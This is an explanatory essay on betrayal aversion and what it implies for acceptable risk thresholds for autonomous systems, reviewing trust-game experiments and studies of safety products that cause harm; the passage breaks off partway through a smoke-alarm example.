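# Betrayal aversion and acceptable risk thresholds for autonomous systems

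## Risk, trust and betrayal: the basic terms

Betrayal aversion is the tendency to dislike a harm more when it comes from broken trust than when an equally likely and equally large harm comes from chance. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have studied it, mostly in dealings between people and in attitudes to faulty products. It is also relevant to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Such systems will injure some people however well they work, and the public may react to those injuries differently than it does to bad luck.

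Suppose a buyer is choosing between two hypothetical ski bindings. A binding clamps the boot to the ski and releases it in a fall, so that the ski does not twist and break the leg. Out of every 100,000 people who ski for a season on the first model, 20 break a leg in falls too awkward for the binding to help. The second model protects skiers in those falls, but its spring occasionally jams, and 20 in 100,000 break a leg because the binding fails to release. The chance of a broken leg is the same with either model, so the two are equally good under standard decision theory. Many people would still prefer the first.

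### Expected harm

"Risk" can mean an unwanted event, the cause of the event, or its probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists two further technical senses. The one that matters for comparing the bindings is probability multiplied by severity, which *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes as the standard meaning in professional risk analysis. "Expected harm" is a clearer name for it. Where several harms are possible, one adds them up:

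expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Here each p is the probability of a harm and each h is its severity. If a broken leg counts as one unit, both bindings have an expected harm of 20/100,000, or 0.0002, per skier per season. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, also includes benefits. The value of each outcome is multiplied by its probability, and the rational choice is the option with the highest total. If the only outcomes considered are broken and unbroken legs, the cause of a break doesn't affect the total.

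In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) propose that a person whose trust fails may bear a "betrayal cost", a psychological loss on top of the material one. They contrast this with the traditional view that "a risk is a risk is a risk". Call the material loss L, the betrayal cost B and the probability of injury p. The first binding then has an expected loss of p × L and the second of p × (L + B). If B is a quarter of L, the buyer treats 20 jams as if they were 25 unlucky falls, and will switch to the second binding only if jams drop below 16 in 100,000. Buyers like this would turn down a version with 18 jams, even though it is safer, and would suffer two more broken legs per 100,000 skiers as a result.

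The buyer is not necessarily making a mistake. Expected utility theory leaves people free to value what they like, and outcomes can include other people's intentions and broken promises. A buyer who minds being let down, and counts that as part of the outcome, can prefer the first binding without inconsistency, but one who claims to care only about avoiding broken legs cannot. It is harder to say whether a regulator should count B on the buyer's behalf, because other people may end up with the broken legs.

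The definition holds probability and size equal because people depart from expected harm for many reasons unrelated to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk gives the example of a person who prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. The second option has half the expected deaths (0.0005 against 0.001), but many cautious people would avoid it because it could end in disaster. Others dislike gambles with unknown odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. For example, engineers can calculate an old component's failure rate from years of records, but for a new one they have only expert estimates. A skier who avoids the second binding because the maker's figure of 20 looks optimistic is worried about p, so we can't yet infer anything about B from that choice.

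### Trust, reliance and betrayal

People rely on many things they do not trust. The usual example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, is an alarm clock. When it breaks, its owner may feel disappointed but has not been betrayed. People can also rely on other people without trusting them. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), recalls the neighbours who used Immanuel Kant's regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they would have had no reason to feel let down. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. It is often mixed with other kinds of reliance, as when a customer relies on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves and also trusts the shopkeeper to want customers to stay unharmed.

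As a rough test, a relationship involved trust, rather than mere reliance, if betrayal and not only disappointment would be a fitting response to the other party's failure. Philosophers disagree about what explains this difference, and their disagreement has some bearing on companies and their products. Good will seems a lot to presume of a stranger, let alone a manufacturer. Richard Holton argues that a person who trusts treats the other as responsible for their actions and is ready to feel betrayed. For Margaret Urban Walker, trust involves expecting people to act as they should, which is more than predicting what they will do. Katherine Hawley's account is the easiest to apply to firms. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will. The commitment may be implicit or come with a role, and the motive for keeping it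 does not matter. A company that sells a ski binding as protection for the leg has therefore plausibly made such a commitment, regardless of how its staff feel about skiers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust recounts Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley's account, in which an enlisted sailor is in the water after a shipwreck. The rescuers kept their commitment to save officers first, although the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, and the sailor felt betrayed because they kept it. Other theorists hold that trusting somebody is simply judging that the risk of relying on them is low. If they are right, a jammed spring is an unlucky outcome like any other, and it is hard to say what betrayal aversion could be an aversion to.

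Researchers also disagree about whether betrayal requires intent. *Betrayal* (2010), a psychological analysis, defines it as the sense of being harmed by a trusted person's intentional actions or omissions. That would exclude the jammed spring, unless somebody at the company knew about the fault and did nothing. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, note that some researchers require a self-interested intention, while others apply the word even to objects that cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Their paper defines betrayal aversion as a strong dislike of violations of trust norms, whether a person anticipates, experiences or witnesses them.

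The broad usage is more convenient for autonomous systems because the narrow one uses a definition to settle a question that experiments should settle. But the broad usage puts a treacherous business partner and a faulty spring under one label, and people's reaction to the partner may be a poor guide to their reaction to the spring.

### Acceptable risk

An acceptable risk is one that a person or an organisation may impose on others, given what those others get in return. The phrase has a descriptive use, for risks that the public tolerates, and a normative one, for risks that would be justified. People can easily assume that a risk is justified because the public tolerates it.

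A right not to be put at risk of harm without consent needs exceptions, because without them it would forbid driving a car through a town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk calls finding a principle for these exceptions the "exemption problem". Part of the answer may be that people exchange risks, as when two neighbours each accept the danger from the other's driving. On this approach, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

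Expected harm alone does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Deliberately dropping a brick from a tall building onto a person differs morally from dropping it without checking who is below, and the difference is not obviously one of probability. It also matters who creates a risk, with what intention, and whether the people exposed to it agreed. Regulators still need a written rule, and this is often a risk threshold, which is a stated level of risk above which a developer may not deploy a system or must change it.

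### Refusing, feeling and punishing

Aimone and colleagues observe that researchers can infer betrayal aversion from a person's reluctance to take a risk or from a greater readiness to punish after the outcome. The feeling of betrayal itself comes between the two. Discussions often conflate all three, but the ski shop example helps separate them. A customer who hears about the jamming spring may refuse to buy the binding. A customer who bought it and broke a leg may feel worse than after an unlucky fall. The injured customer, or a stranger who reads about the case, may want the company punished.

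Any of these can occur without the others. A skier may bitterly resent the manufacturer but buy the same model next winter because it is the lightest on sale. A juror may vote for heavy damages against a carmaker and still drive one of its cars.

This is partly because, before the purchase, the harm of betrayal, B, counts only in proportion to its probability, as p × B. With the figures above, that is 0.00005 of a broken leg, which a modest discount could easily outweigh. After the accident, one person bears all of B, so people can feel strongly about a betrayal afterwards even if they did very little to avoid it beforehand. Punishment also involves other considerations that a bystander who has lost nothing can care about, such as who knew about the fault, who could have fixed it, and whether a fine would make the next manufacturer more careful.

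Experiments on betrayal variously measure refusal, feeling and punishment. Offering people a choice between a sure payment and a gamble that depends on a stranger's honesty measures refusal. Bohnet and colleagues point out that people may also take satisfaction in seeing their trust honoured, so a refusal reflects the expected pain of betrayal minus the expected satisfaction of finding the other person trustworthy. A questionnaire about how upset someone would be measures a forecast of feeling, since the respondent usually has only a story to go on. Asking people to set a prison sentence or an award of damages measures punishment, which is usually hypothetical. A regulator setting a threshold would want evidence of the accident rate people demand before using a product, and evidence that they punish a company harshly for a certain kind of accident does not establish that they would demand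 a lower rate.

### Why autonomous systems are a hard case

A driverless taxi chooses when to pull out into traffic, and a software agent with access to a company's code may decide which files to change, whereas a ski binding does only one thing. A navigation app that proposes a route falls outside the definition because the driver decides whether to follow it. The definition is imprecise for the simplest systems, and a thermostat nearly qualifies, but the difficult cases involve systems that are much more autonomous.

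Betrayal requires a betrayer, who can be harder to identify when an autonomous system is involved than when a business partner is dishonest. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) starts from the need to identify who trusts whom, which varies even within software development. A programmer may rely on an agent, one agent on another's output, and an organisation on the whole arrangement. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. They argue that the system may cause a harm, but its developers bear the ethical responsibility. This distinction also explains how someone can use a product every day while distrusting the company behind it.

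A company's interests also affect whether people have reason to trust its system. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses a scoring system to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Even if independent agencies certified the system on every count, customers would still have reason to distrust it, because the insurer gains when the system overestimates their risk. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can betray anyone. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, hold that strictly speaking it cannot, though people may react to its failures much as they react to a person's.

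Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian. If a sensor failed in a way no one could have foreseen, the case looks like bad luck, or at most like disappointed reliance on a machine. If the company had known about the fault for months and kept its cars on the road, the company is the obvious candidate for the betrayer. In an awkward case between these two, the company had said openly that its cars would cause a certain number of such accidents a year, fewer than human drivers do, and this was one of them. The pedestrian's family may still feel betrayed, even though the company kept its word.

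The pedestrian also never bought a ride or agreed to anything. Trust may still be involved, because Baier allows that people can trust strangers without noticing it. But it is harder to call the arrangement a fair exchange of risks. Two drivers endanger each other, while a pedestrian poses no comparable danger to a taxi company, so the argument for accepting the risk has to rest on what pedestrians gain from the taxis, perhaps safer streets.

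Three practical questions depend on how people respond to cases like these. The first is how many accidents, and of which kinds, the public will tolerate from autonomous systems. The second is where regulators should set risk thresholds, and whether they should be stricter for harms that people experience as betrayals. The third is whether a developer whose system has failed is better off reporting the failure or concealing it, given how people may react if they find out later.

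## Betrayal aversion between people: the trust-game experiments

Economists measure betrayal aversion mainly by observing when people refuse a gamble for real money. They compare how good the odds must be for people to accept when a stranger decides the outcome and when chance does. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the method, and most later experiments either copy it or try to correct its flaws.

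### One gamble in three versions

The method uses a trust game with two players, an investor and a partner. The investor can take a sure payment of 10 points, which also gives the partner 10, or let the partner choose between two options. The good option gives both players 15 points, and the bad one gives the investor 8 and the partner 22. In the American sessions, each point was worth a dollar.

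Leaving the decision to the partner raises the total from 20 points to 30. But a partner who cares only about money will take the 22, and an investor who expects this should keep the 10. The players are anonymous and play once, so the partner has no reputation to protect and the investor cannot retaliate.

An investor might refuse for reasons unrelated to betrayal. Some people dislike any gamble, and others may mind getting 8 while somebody else gets 22, whatever the cause. Bohnet and Zeckhauser therefore ran two further versions. In the solo decision, there is no partner, and chance determines whether the investor gets 15 or 8. The risky dictator game differs from the trust game only in that chance picks the outcome, while a second person receives the partner's payment without making a choice. If investors demand better odds in the trust game than in the risky dictator game, neither general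 caution nor envy of the other player's payment obviously explains the difference.

### Asking for a minimum acceptable probability

The experimenters ask for a minimum acceptable probability (MAP), the lowest chance of the good outcome at which a person prefers the gamble to a sure payment. In the trust game, they ask how likely it must be that the partner chose the good option. Counting refusals would not be enough, since an investor may refuse simply because they believe most strangers are selfish. An investor who cared only about average winnings would answer 2/7, or about 0.29, the value of p at which the average payoff from trusting, 8 + 7p, equals the sure payment of 10.

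While the investors write down their MAPs, each partner decides what to do if trusted. The experimenters then calculate p\*, the share of partners who chose the good option. If p\* is at least as high as an investor's MAP, the gamble goes ahead and the investor receives whatever their own partner chose. Otherwise both players get 10. In the two chance versions, a sealed envelope at the front of the room contains p\*, and the experimenters settle the gamble by drawing a marble from a bowl. They use the same p\* as in the trust game but do not tell participants where the number came from.

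The procedure is meant to give investors a reason to report their true thresholds. Suppose an investor would accept the gamble at 40% or better. If she writes 60% and p\* turns out to be 50%, she gets the sure payment and misses a gamble she wanted. If she writes 20% and p\* is 29%, she must take a gamble she considers worse than the sure payment. Nothing she writes can change p\*, so she gains nothing by misreporting. Bohnet and Zeckhauser compare her to a shopper who states the most she would pay for something, knowing that if the market price is lower she will pay only that price.

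Her expectations about strangers should not matter either. A cynic and an optimist can both be willing to trust at 40%, even if the cynic doubts p\* will be that high. Bohnet and colleagues argue that the same holds for people who dislike unknown odds. Critics dispute this last claim because it assumes that investors maximise expected utility.

### Results from six countries

The first experiment, with 145 participants in Boston, produced a mean MAP of 0.54 in the trust game, against 0.32 in the risky dictator game and 0.37 in the solo decision. Only 9 of the 31 partners chose the good option. Four years later, Bohnet and colleagues added students from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, for a total of 833 participants. They scaled the stakes in each country to the hourly wage of a student research assistant. Because the 833 include the original 145, the American figures below are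 not an independent replication.

| Country | MAP, trust game | MAP, risky dictator game | Gap (percentage points) | Partners who chose the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 8 | 35% |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 9 | 29% |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 11 | 28% |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 16 | 46% |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 22 | 29% |
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 25 | 32% |
| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 15 | |

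An investor with the overall average MAPs would accept a 50% chance of the good outcome if it depended on a marble draw, but refuse if it depended on a stranger's choice. The gamble is worth 11.50 points on average, so refusing it gives up an expected 1.50 points. In practice, the chance that a partner would prove trustworthy was well below 50%, and most investors' MAPs were too high for them to trust their partners.

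The gap is positive in every country but statistically significant in only four. In Switzerland it is significant only at the 10% level in the simplest test, but at the usual 5% level once the analysis accounts for age, gender and wealth. Brazil and China show no significant gap, but the groups were small (21 investors in each of the two Chinese games), so a real gap of 8 or 9 points could easily have gone undetected. The table is also a poor basis for ranking countries, because only Oman stood out from the pooled sample, and even its difference from the United States was not significant in the regressions.

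Women required higher minimum acceptable probabilities (MAPs) than men in both the trust game and the risky dictator game, but the difference between the games was almost the same for both sexes, at 14 percentage points for women and 15 for men. The mean MAP in the solo decision was 0.45, not significantly different from 0.40 in the risky dictator game. Paying a second person therefore had little net effect, perhaps because some investors liked the larger total and others disliked the unequal split.

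### The size of the betrayal cost

Bohnet and colleagues use a simple model to express the gap as a loss of utility. They set the utility of the good outcome at 1, that of the bad outcome at 0, and that of the sure payment at s. When chance decides and the good outcome has probability p, the gamble's expected utility is p, so the investor is indifferent when p = s. The MAP in the risky dictator game is therefore s.

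Now suppose that a bad outcome has a utility of −b, instead of 0, when the partner causes it. The MAP in the trust game satisfies

MAP × 1 + (1 − MAP) × (−b) = s

Collecting the terms in MAP gives MAP × (1 + b) = s + b, and so

MAP = (s + b) / (1 + b)

b = (MAP − s) / (1 − MAP)

With the overall averages, s is 0.40 and the MAP in the trust game is 0.55, so b is 0.15/0.45, or about 0.33.

The unit is the difference in utility between getting 15 points and getting 8. Betrayal therefore lowers utility by a third of that difference, in addition to the effect of the lost money. For someone who values every point equally, this would be about 2.3 points, so 8 points from a selfish partner would feel like 5.7 points from an unlucky draw. Getting 8 points instead of the sure payment of 10 lowers utility by 0.40 when chance is responsible and by 0.73, nearly twice as much, when a partner is.

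This b plays the same role as the betrayal cost B in the ski-binding example, but it is not a general exchange rate between betrayal and other harms. It is net of any pleasure at having trust honoured. Each participant played only one game, so b cannot be calculated for individuals, and because the formula is nonlinear, applying it to two group averages does not give the average b across people. The nonlinearity also means that similar gaps can produce quite different values of b. Oman's gap is only slightly larger than the American one, but b is 0.89 in Oman and 0.48 in the United States, because Omani investors already required a high probability of a good outcome when chance decided the result. In Brazil, b is 0.16.

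Bohnet and colleagues suggest that political leaders would rather face a 1% chance of dying in an accident than a 0.8% chance of being killed by a subordinate. This may well be true, but an experiment with a few dollars at stake and minimum acceptable probabilities (MAPs) near one half cannot establish it.

### Losing control or being betrayed

The formula assumes that the extra cost falls only on investors whose partners let them down. Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider an alternative, in which people simply dislike giving up control to somebody else. They would then pay a cost K whenever they trust, even if the partner turns out to be honest. Using the same scale as before, the condition for indifference becomes

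MAP − K = s

With the overall averages, K is 0.15, so a cost of 0.15 for every investor who trusts explains the gap exactly as well as a cost of 0.33 for those who are betrayed. MAPs alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations, or to rule out several others that Bohnet and Zeckhauser list, such as the effort of judging a stranger, discomfort at putting someone on the spot, or a dislike of profiting from another person's kindness.

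Their reply draws on experiments in which employers offer a high wage in the hope of getting hard work. Employers will pay to punish workers who take the wage and slack off, which makes sense if they feel betrayed but not if they merely dislike giving up control. These experiments show that people resent betrayal after it happens, but not that fear of betrayal made investors refuse.

In *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, Butler and Miller (2015) tested the control explanation more directly. They kept the payoffs of the original game but varied how much the outcome could reflect the partner's wishes. The investors were 158 undergraduates in Milan, and the partners were a handful of graduate students in another room. In three of the four conditions, the outcome depended on which of 17 cells came up, and each cell contained either the good outcome or the bad one.

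| How the outcome came about | Mean MAP |
|---|---|
| The partner chose it directly, as in the trust game | 0.54 |
| The partner knew the stakes but picked a cell without seeing its contents | 0.37 |
| The partner picked a cell without knowing that there was a game | 0.50 |
| A random device picked the cell, and the partner knew the stakes | 0.47 |

Investors were most willing to gamble on a partner who wanted the 22 points but could not see how to get them, and even preferred this partner to the random device. If investors only disliked ceding control to a human, the first three MAPs would have been about equal and all higher than the fourth. Butler and Miller suggest that people react badly to a competent rival and may enjoy the thought of an incompetent one accidentally doing them a favour.

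The result is strong evidence against a simple aversion to ceding control, but weaker evidence for betrayal aversion. A partner who does not know there is a game cannot betray anybody, yet investors demanded nearly the same odds from such a partner (0.50) as from one who chose freely (0.54). The difference was not significant. The central comparison, between free choice and the random device, was only just significant on a one-sided test. Butler and Miller also warn that some of their comparisons change two things at once.

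Other experiments do find that people value control for its own sake. In Humphrey and Mondorf's experiment, investors were as wary of a partner who could not intentionally choose the outcome as of one who could. The partner had to guess whether the investor was born in an odd or an even year, and the payoffs depended on whether the guess was correct. Butler and Miller object that students in the same cohort are not evenly split between odd and even birth years, so a partner could guess better than chance and might still have been able to aim for the selfish outcome. Humphrey and Mondorf also ran their conditions on different days, which could have added enough noise to hide a difference.

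### Trouble with the method

The MAP question is hard because most people have never had to name a threshold probability, and even with a comprehension quiz some participants may not see why answering honestly is in their interest. To test whether this confusion produces the gap, Simone Quercia replaced the single question with a list of choices, expressed probabilities as frequencies ("so many out of a hundred"), and rewrote the instructions. Participants understood the task better, but *Conditional cooperation and betrayal aversion* (Cubitt, Gächter and Quercia, 2017) reports that betrayal aversion was about the same with either format. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

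Even with a clearer question, participants may expect different odds in the two games. In the trust game they can draw on their experience of strangers. In the risky dictator game they have only a sealed envelope, and they may assume that every p\* from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Under expected utility theory these expectations don't affect the MAP, which depends only on how much a person likes the three outcomes. But people often judge outcomes against what they expected and feel a shortfall as a loss, so different expectations could produce different MAPs without any betrayal aversion.

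Participants' expectations seem to affect the MAPs they state. In *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, Polipciuc and Strobel (2023) had the same participants state MAPs under better and worse prospects, and found that they stated lower MAPs when prospects were worse. This is a problem for the method, but it does not necessarily explain the gap. If people expect worse odds from strangers than from an envelope, the bias should lower MAPs in the trust game and hide some betrayal aversion. It would exaggerate betrayal aversion only if people were more pessimistic about the envelope, perhaps because they suspected the experimenters of rigging the odds. Without knowing what participants expected in each game, researchers can't tell which way to correct the results.

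### Unknown odds

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) make the most thorough objection, in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*. Neither game tells the investor what p\* is, so a dislike of unknown odds (ambiguity aversion) might affect the investor's answer. Bohnet and colleagues had ruled this out by treating the MAP as a series of separate decisions, such as whether to take the gamble if p\* were 30%, or if it were 31%. The odds are known in each decision, so ambiguity aversion should not affect it.

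Li and colleagues doubt that people think this way. An investor names one number before p\* is revealed, and that number affects the overall chances of finishing with 15, 10 or 8 points. A high MAP makes the sure 10 more likely, so someone who dislikes unknown odds may name a high MAP as protection, even if they would accept a gamble with known odds of 30%.

Their worked example has an investor with no betrayal cost at all, who would accept known odds of 25%. In the trust game this investor thinks there is a one-half chance that p\* is 29%, and otherwise considers every value equally likely. In the risky dictator game the investor considers every value equally likely from the start. The calculation then asks which MAP is best for people with different attitudes to uncertainty:

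- An investor who follows expected utility theory answers 0.25 in both games, as Bohnet and colleagues assumed.
- An investor who under- and overweights uncertain probabilities to a degree that is common in studies of known risks answers 0.40 in the trust game and 0.31 in the risky dictator game.
- A strongly ambiguity-averse investor answers 0.73 and 0.39.

The middle case produces a gap of nine points, as large as the one in China, and the third produces a larger gap than any in the six-country study. The example shows that MAPs can mimic betrayal aversion, but not that they did. It depends on people being more pessimistic about the trust game, and with these beliefs the bias runs in the opposite direction to the one Polipciuc and Strobel observed. The incentives are also very weak. In the middle case, answering 0.40 instead of 0.25 in the trust game raises the value of the game from 0.379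 to 0.383, on a scale where getting 15 points for certain is worth 1, and few participants would notice the difference. This is also a problem for the original method, because participants lose almost nothing by answering carelessly.

Li and colleagues then ran an experiment that did not use MAPs. They assigned 248 students in Rotterdam to bet on one of three things: the letter on a card from a deck of unknown composition, which of three snacks a fellow student had chosen, or whether a partner in a trust game had chosen the generous option, the selfish option or a compromise between them. For each possible result, and for each pair of results, the experimenters looked for the known chance of winning €15 that a student found as attractive as a bet on it.

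These answers give a measure of ambiguity aversion that does not depend on what the students believed. For somebody who is indifferent to ambiguity, the average values of the single results and of the pairs add up to 1, and a lower sum indicates aversion. For the cards, the averages were about 0.33 and 0.60, so the sum was 0.07 below 1. It was 0.01 below 1 for the snacks and 0.05 above 1 for the trust game. If anything, the students were more comfortable betting on a partner's choice than on a card, and Li and colleagues conclude that there was no betrayal aversion.

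Students in the trust-game group distinguished less sharply between likely and unlikely results. Someone who treats all odds as close to even will be relatively willing to trust a partner when the good outcome is unlikely, and relatively unwilling when it is likely. Betrayal aversion that appears only at favourable odds might therefore come from difficulty in judging people.

The experiment may miss much of the effect of betrayal aversion because students bet on what the partner would do, and some of the bets paid out if the partner was selfish. A student who hates selfish behaviour might dislike losing a bet on generosity, but the measure averages over bets in both directions, so dislike of the selfish choice could largely cancel out. The study is better evidence about how people handle uncertainty about others than about the pain of being let down by them. Its results also make it harder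 to explain the six-country gap by ambiguity. If unknown human choices bother people less than unknown cards do, this should lower MAPs in the trust game. The ambiguity account therefore has to rely on differences in expectations, which the original experiments did not measure.

### Not finding out

Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don’t know won’t hurt you*, avoid most of these difficulties by comparing two trust games instead of a trust game and a lottery. In the ordinary game, an investor who trusts receives what their own partner decided, so a low payment reveals a betrayal. In the modified game, the payment depends on a decision drawn at random from the whole pool of partners. The chance of a low payment is the same, but the investor never learns what their own partner did.

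Investors invested about one-third less when they might find out that their partner had betrayed them than when they could not. Human decisions determine the payment in both games, and the odds are equally uncertain, so the difference should not come from ambiguity, different expectations or ceding control to people in general. Aimone and Houser suggest that people manage their emotions in advance by avoiding situations where they could discover a betrayal, and that this is one reason people like to trade through impersonal institutions.

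This is the best evidence that the prospect of betrayal itself makes people refuse, though it doesn't quite settle what they find painful. Someone who learns that their partner was selfish also learns that trusting that partner was a mistake, and people may want to avoid feeling foolish as much as feeling betrayed. The evidence also shows that the emotional harm depends on what the investor learns. An investor who gets 8 points from the pool has lost money through somebody's selfishness, but has no particular person to blame.

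### When people know the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) removed the uncertainty about the odds by telling investors what share of partners was trustworthy, and compared the trust game with a lottery that had the same odds. Investors could keep 5 units of money or risk them to win either 10 or nothing. When 80% of partners were trustworthy, people were as willing to trust as to play the lottery. When 46% were, people were more willing to trust than to play the lottery, although the gamble was worth 4.6 units on average, less than the 5 they could keep.

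Fetchenhauer and Dunning explain this by "principled trustfulness". On their account, refusing to trust a stranger implies that the stranger looks dishonest, and many people are uncomfortable doing that even when they are sceptical. In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) ran two laboratory experiments with 841 participants and varied the payoffs. They matched participants' beliefs about their chances in the trust game and the lottery, including the distribution of those beliefs. Again they found no betrayal aversion, and people risked money more readily on a person than on a lottery.

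A possible weakness of the earlier study is that the lottery paid no second person. Some people may have trusted because it made somebody else better off, which would offset any aversion to betrayal. The risky dictator game is designed to remove this influence, although in the six-country study the second person's payment made little difference on balance. The way people refuse may also matter. Turning down a particular stranger could feel like an insult, whereas naming a high MAP feels more impersonal. If so, both findings could be right, because the discomfort of showing distrust would outweigh the fear of betrayal in the first setting but not the second.

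Cubitt and colleagues did find betrayal aversion with known odds, but in a hypothetical choice. They asked people to imagine taking a taxi from an airport. One company charges a fixed $12. The other uses a meter and usually charges $8, but one ride in five costs $16. Half of the participants read that bad weather causes the expensive rides, and the others read that some drivers take detours to make more money. Of those who read about the weather, 45% chose the fixed fare, compared with 64% of those who read about the detours. In a larger replication with 600 people, the figures were 47% and 57%.

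The effect in the larger study came from "conditional cooperators", people who contribute to a common pot as long as others do. The share of them choosing the fixed fare rose from 46% to 60%, while the share of free riders choosing it did not rise. The taxi question is more vivid and easier to understand than the MAP. But nobody paid a fare, and some participants may have chosen the fixed fare to avoid giving business to a company that employs cheats, a motive closer to punishment than to fear of betrayal.

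### How secure the effect is

Replications using the original method usually find a smaller gap in the same direction. Cubitt and colleagues found that the average MAP among 273 investors in Nottingham was 0.52 in the trust game and 0.47 in the risky dictator game. This five-point gap was significant, but it implies a b of only about 0.10, less than a third of the six-country figure. They also list four other studies with gaps of 4 to 8 points, including one by Aimone and colleagues in which each person played both versions. These results make the 15-point average from 2008 look high, and the 22-point gap from Boston even higher.

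Experiments that fix the odds and tell participants what they are provide weaker evidence of betrayal aversion. *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) reviews the literature and concludes that most of these experiments find no important role for it. In one of the reviewed studies, Engelmann and colleagues used several control games to separate betrayal aversion from caution, expectations and concern for the other player. Betrayal aversion mattered on its own only when people believed that partners were extremely trustworthy, more so than partners are in practice. The exceptions in the review are Aimone and Houser's experiment and one that Polipciuc ran with Strobel. Polipciuc and Strobel found a gap in an ordinary trust game but none when the two players' interests were aligned, as one would expect if people fear bad intentions.

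Brain-imaging work has also found evidence of betrayal aversion. According to *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of trust experiments, investors who played dozens of rounds trusted 63% of the time when a computer made random decisions and 49% of the time when human partners had decided. In both cases another person received the partner's payment, so concern for that person's income does not explain the difference. However, male investors accounted for the effect, whereas the six-country study had found almost equal gaps for men and women.

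Polipciuc's own results illustrate how unstable the effect can be. Polipciuc tested students a month after their university had assigned them to social groups and again seven months later, using a design adapted from Aimone and Houser's, which held each investor's beliefs constant. The first experiment found betrayal aversion, and the second, with a very similar design, did not. The first also supplied some of the data for the study with Strobel, so the two positive findings are not fully independent. In the doctoral thesis *An exploration of trust, betrayal, & social identity* (2023), Polipciuc writes that the results are hard to reconcile and warns against inferring much from any single study.

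It is fairly well established that people dislike being betrayed and will sometimes give up money to avoid finding out that they were. It is much less certain that this makes them refuse more risks overall, because reluctance to show distrust can have an equally strong opposite effect. For small sums and anonymous partners, b is more plausibly around 0.1 than 0.33 when investors do not know the odds, and the net effect may be zero or negative when they do.

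## Safety products that cause the harm they should prevent

In trust games, where a stranger can cost an investor a few dollars, betrayal aversion is small and does not appear in every experiment. The effect is far larger in surveys about safety products. When people imagine choosing an airbag, a smoke alarm or a vaccine, most would accept nearly twice the risk of death to avoid a tiny chance that the product itself kills them. Harm caused by a product meant to prevent it is called a safety-product betrayal. The word "betrayal" is used broadly here, because an airbag has no intentions and its makers may have done nothing wrong.

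Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff reported the effect in *Betrayal aversion: When agents of protection become agents of harm* (2003). In some of the paper's five studies, people decided how harshly to punish a crime or product failure that had already happened. In others, they chose between products that might harm them.

### Heavier penalties for protectors

Suppose $1,000 is stolen from a shop's till. The shop loses the same amount whether the thief is a passer-by or its security guard, but many people would think worse of the guard. Koehler and Gershoff compared reactions to the same bad act by culprits with and without a duty to protect the victim. Participants chose harsher hypothetical penalties for culprits with that duty and reported stronger negative emotions. They reacted the same way to product failures.

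A guard's theft may draw a harsher penalty partly because it does more harm. Koehler and Gershoff point out that it also damages the victims' ability to trust other guards and undermines their sense of social order. A family whose babysitter steals from them may never feel comfortable hiring another. Because the two thefts have different consequences even when the dollar loss is the same, the gap in penalties doesn't give a value for the betrayal cost B.

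People might also punish protectors more as a deterrent, because protectors have more opportunities to do harm. A guard has keys and knows when the shop is empty, so even a legislator who felt no resentment could want a stiffer sentence. This is probably not what most participants had in mind, because people tend to ignore deterrence when they set penalties. In *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law* (1993), Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov described harms from vaccines and birth control pills. In one version of a case, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce safe products. In another, it would make the company more likely to stop selling the product, which would leave less safe ones on the market. Most respondents, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both versions. If people also ignore these effects when they punish safety-product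 betrayals, their penalties could remove a product that saves more lives than it takes.

Penalties for product failures are also hard to interpret because the manufacturer, which promised the protection, pays them. Participants may therefore have felt betrayed by the company rather than the device. In one of their 2003 studies, on reactions to an exploding airbag, Koehler and Gershoff found that a perceived breakdown in social order statistically accounted for the negative emotions that went with broken trust. This suggests that people were thinking of the carmakers and safety agencies that had approved the airbag, not only the airbag itself. But the statistics cannot show whether the perception or the emotions came first, since people who are already upset may be more likely to believe that society's protections are failing.

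### Two smoke alarms

Like the trust games, the choice studies measure refusal. The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion*, a blog post about this research, quotes one of the questions, in which a renter chooses between two apartments with different smoke alarms. In a nighttime fire with one of the usual causes, occupants have a 2% chance of dying with the weaker alarm and a 1% chance with the better one. However, the better alarm's wiring sometimes starts electrical fires, which add 0.01% to the risk of death.

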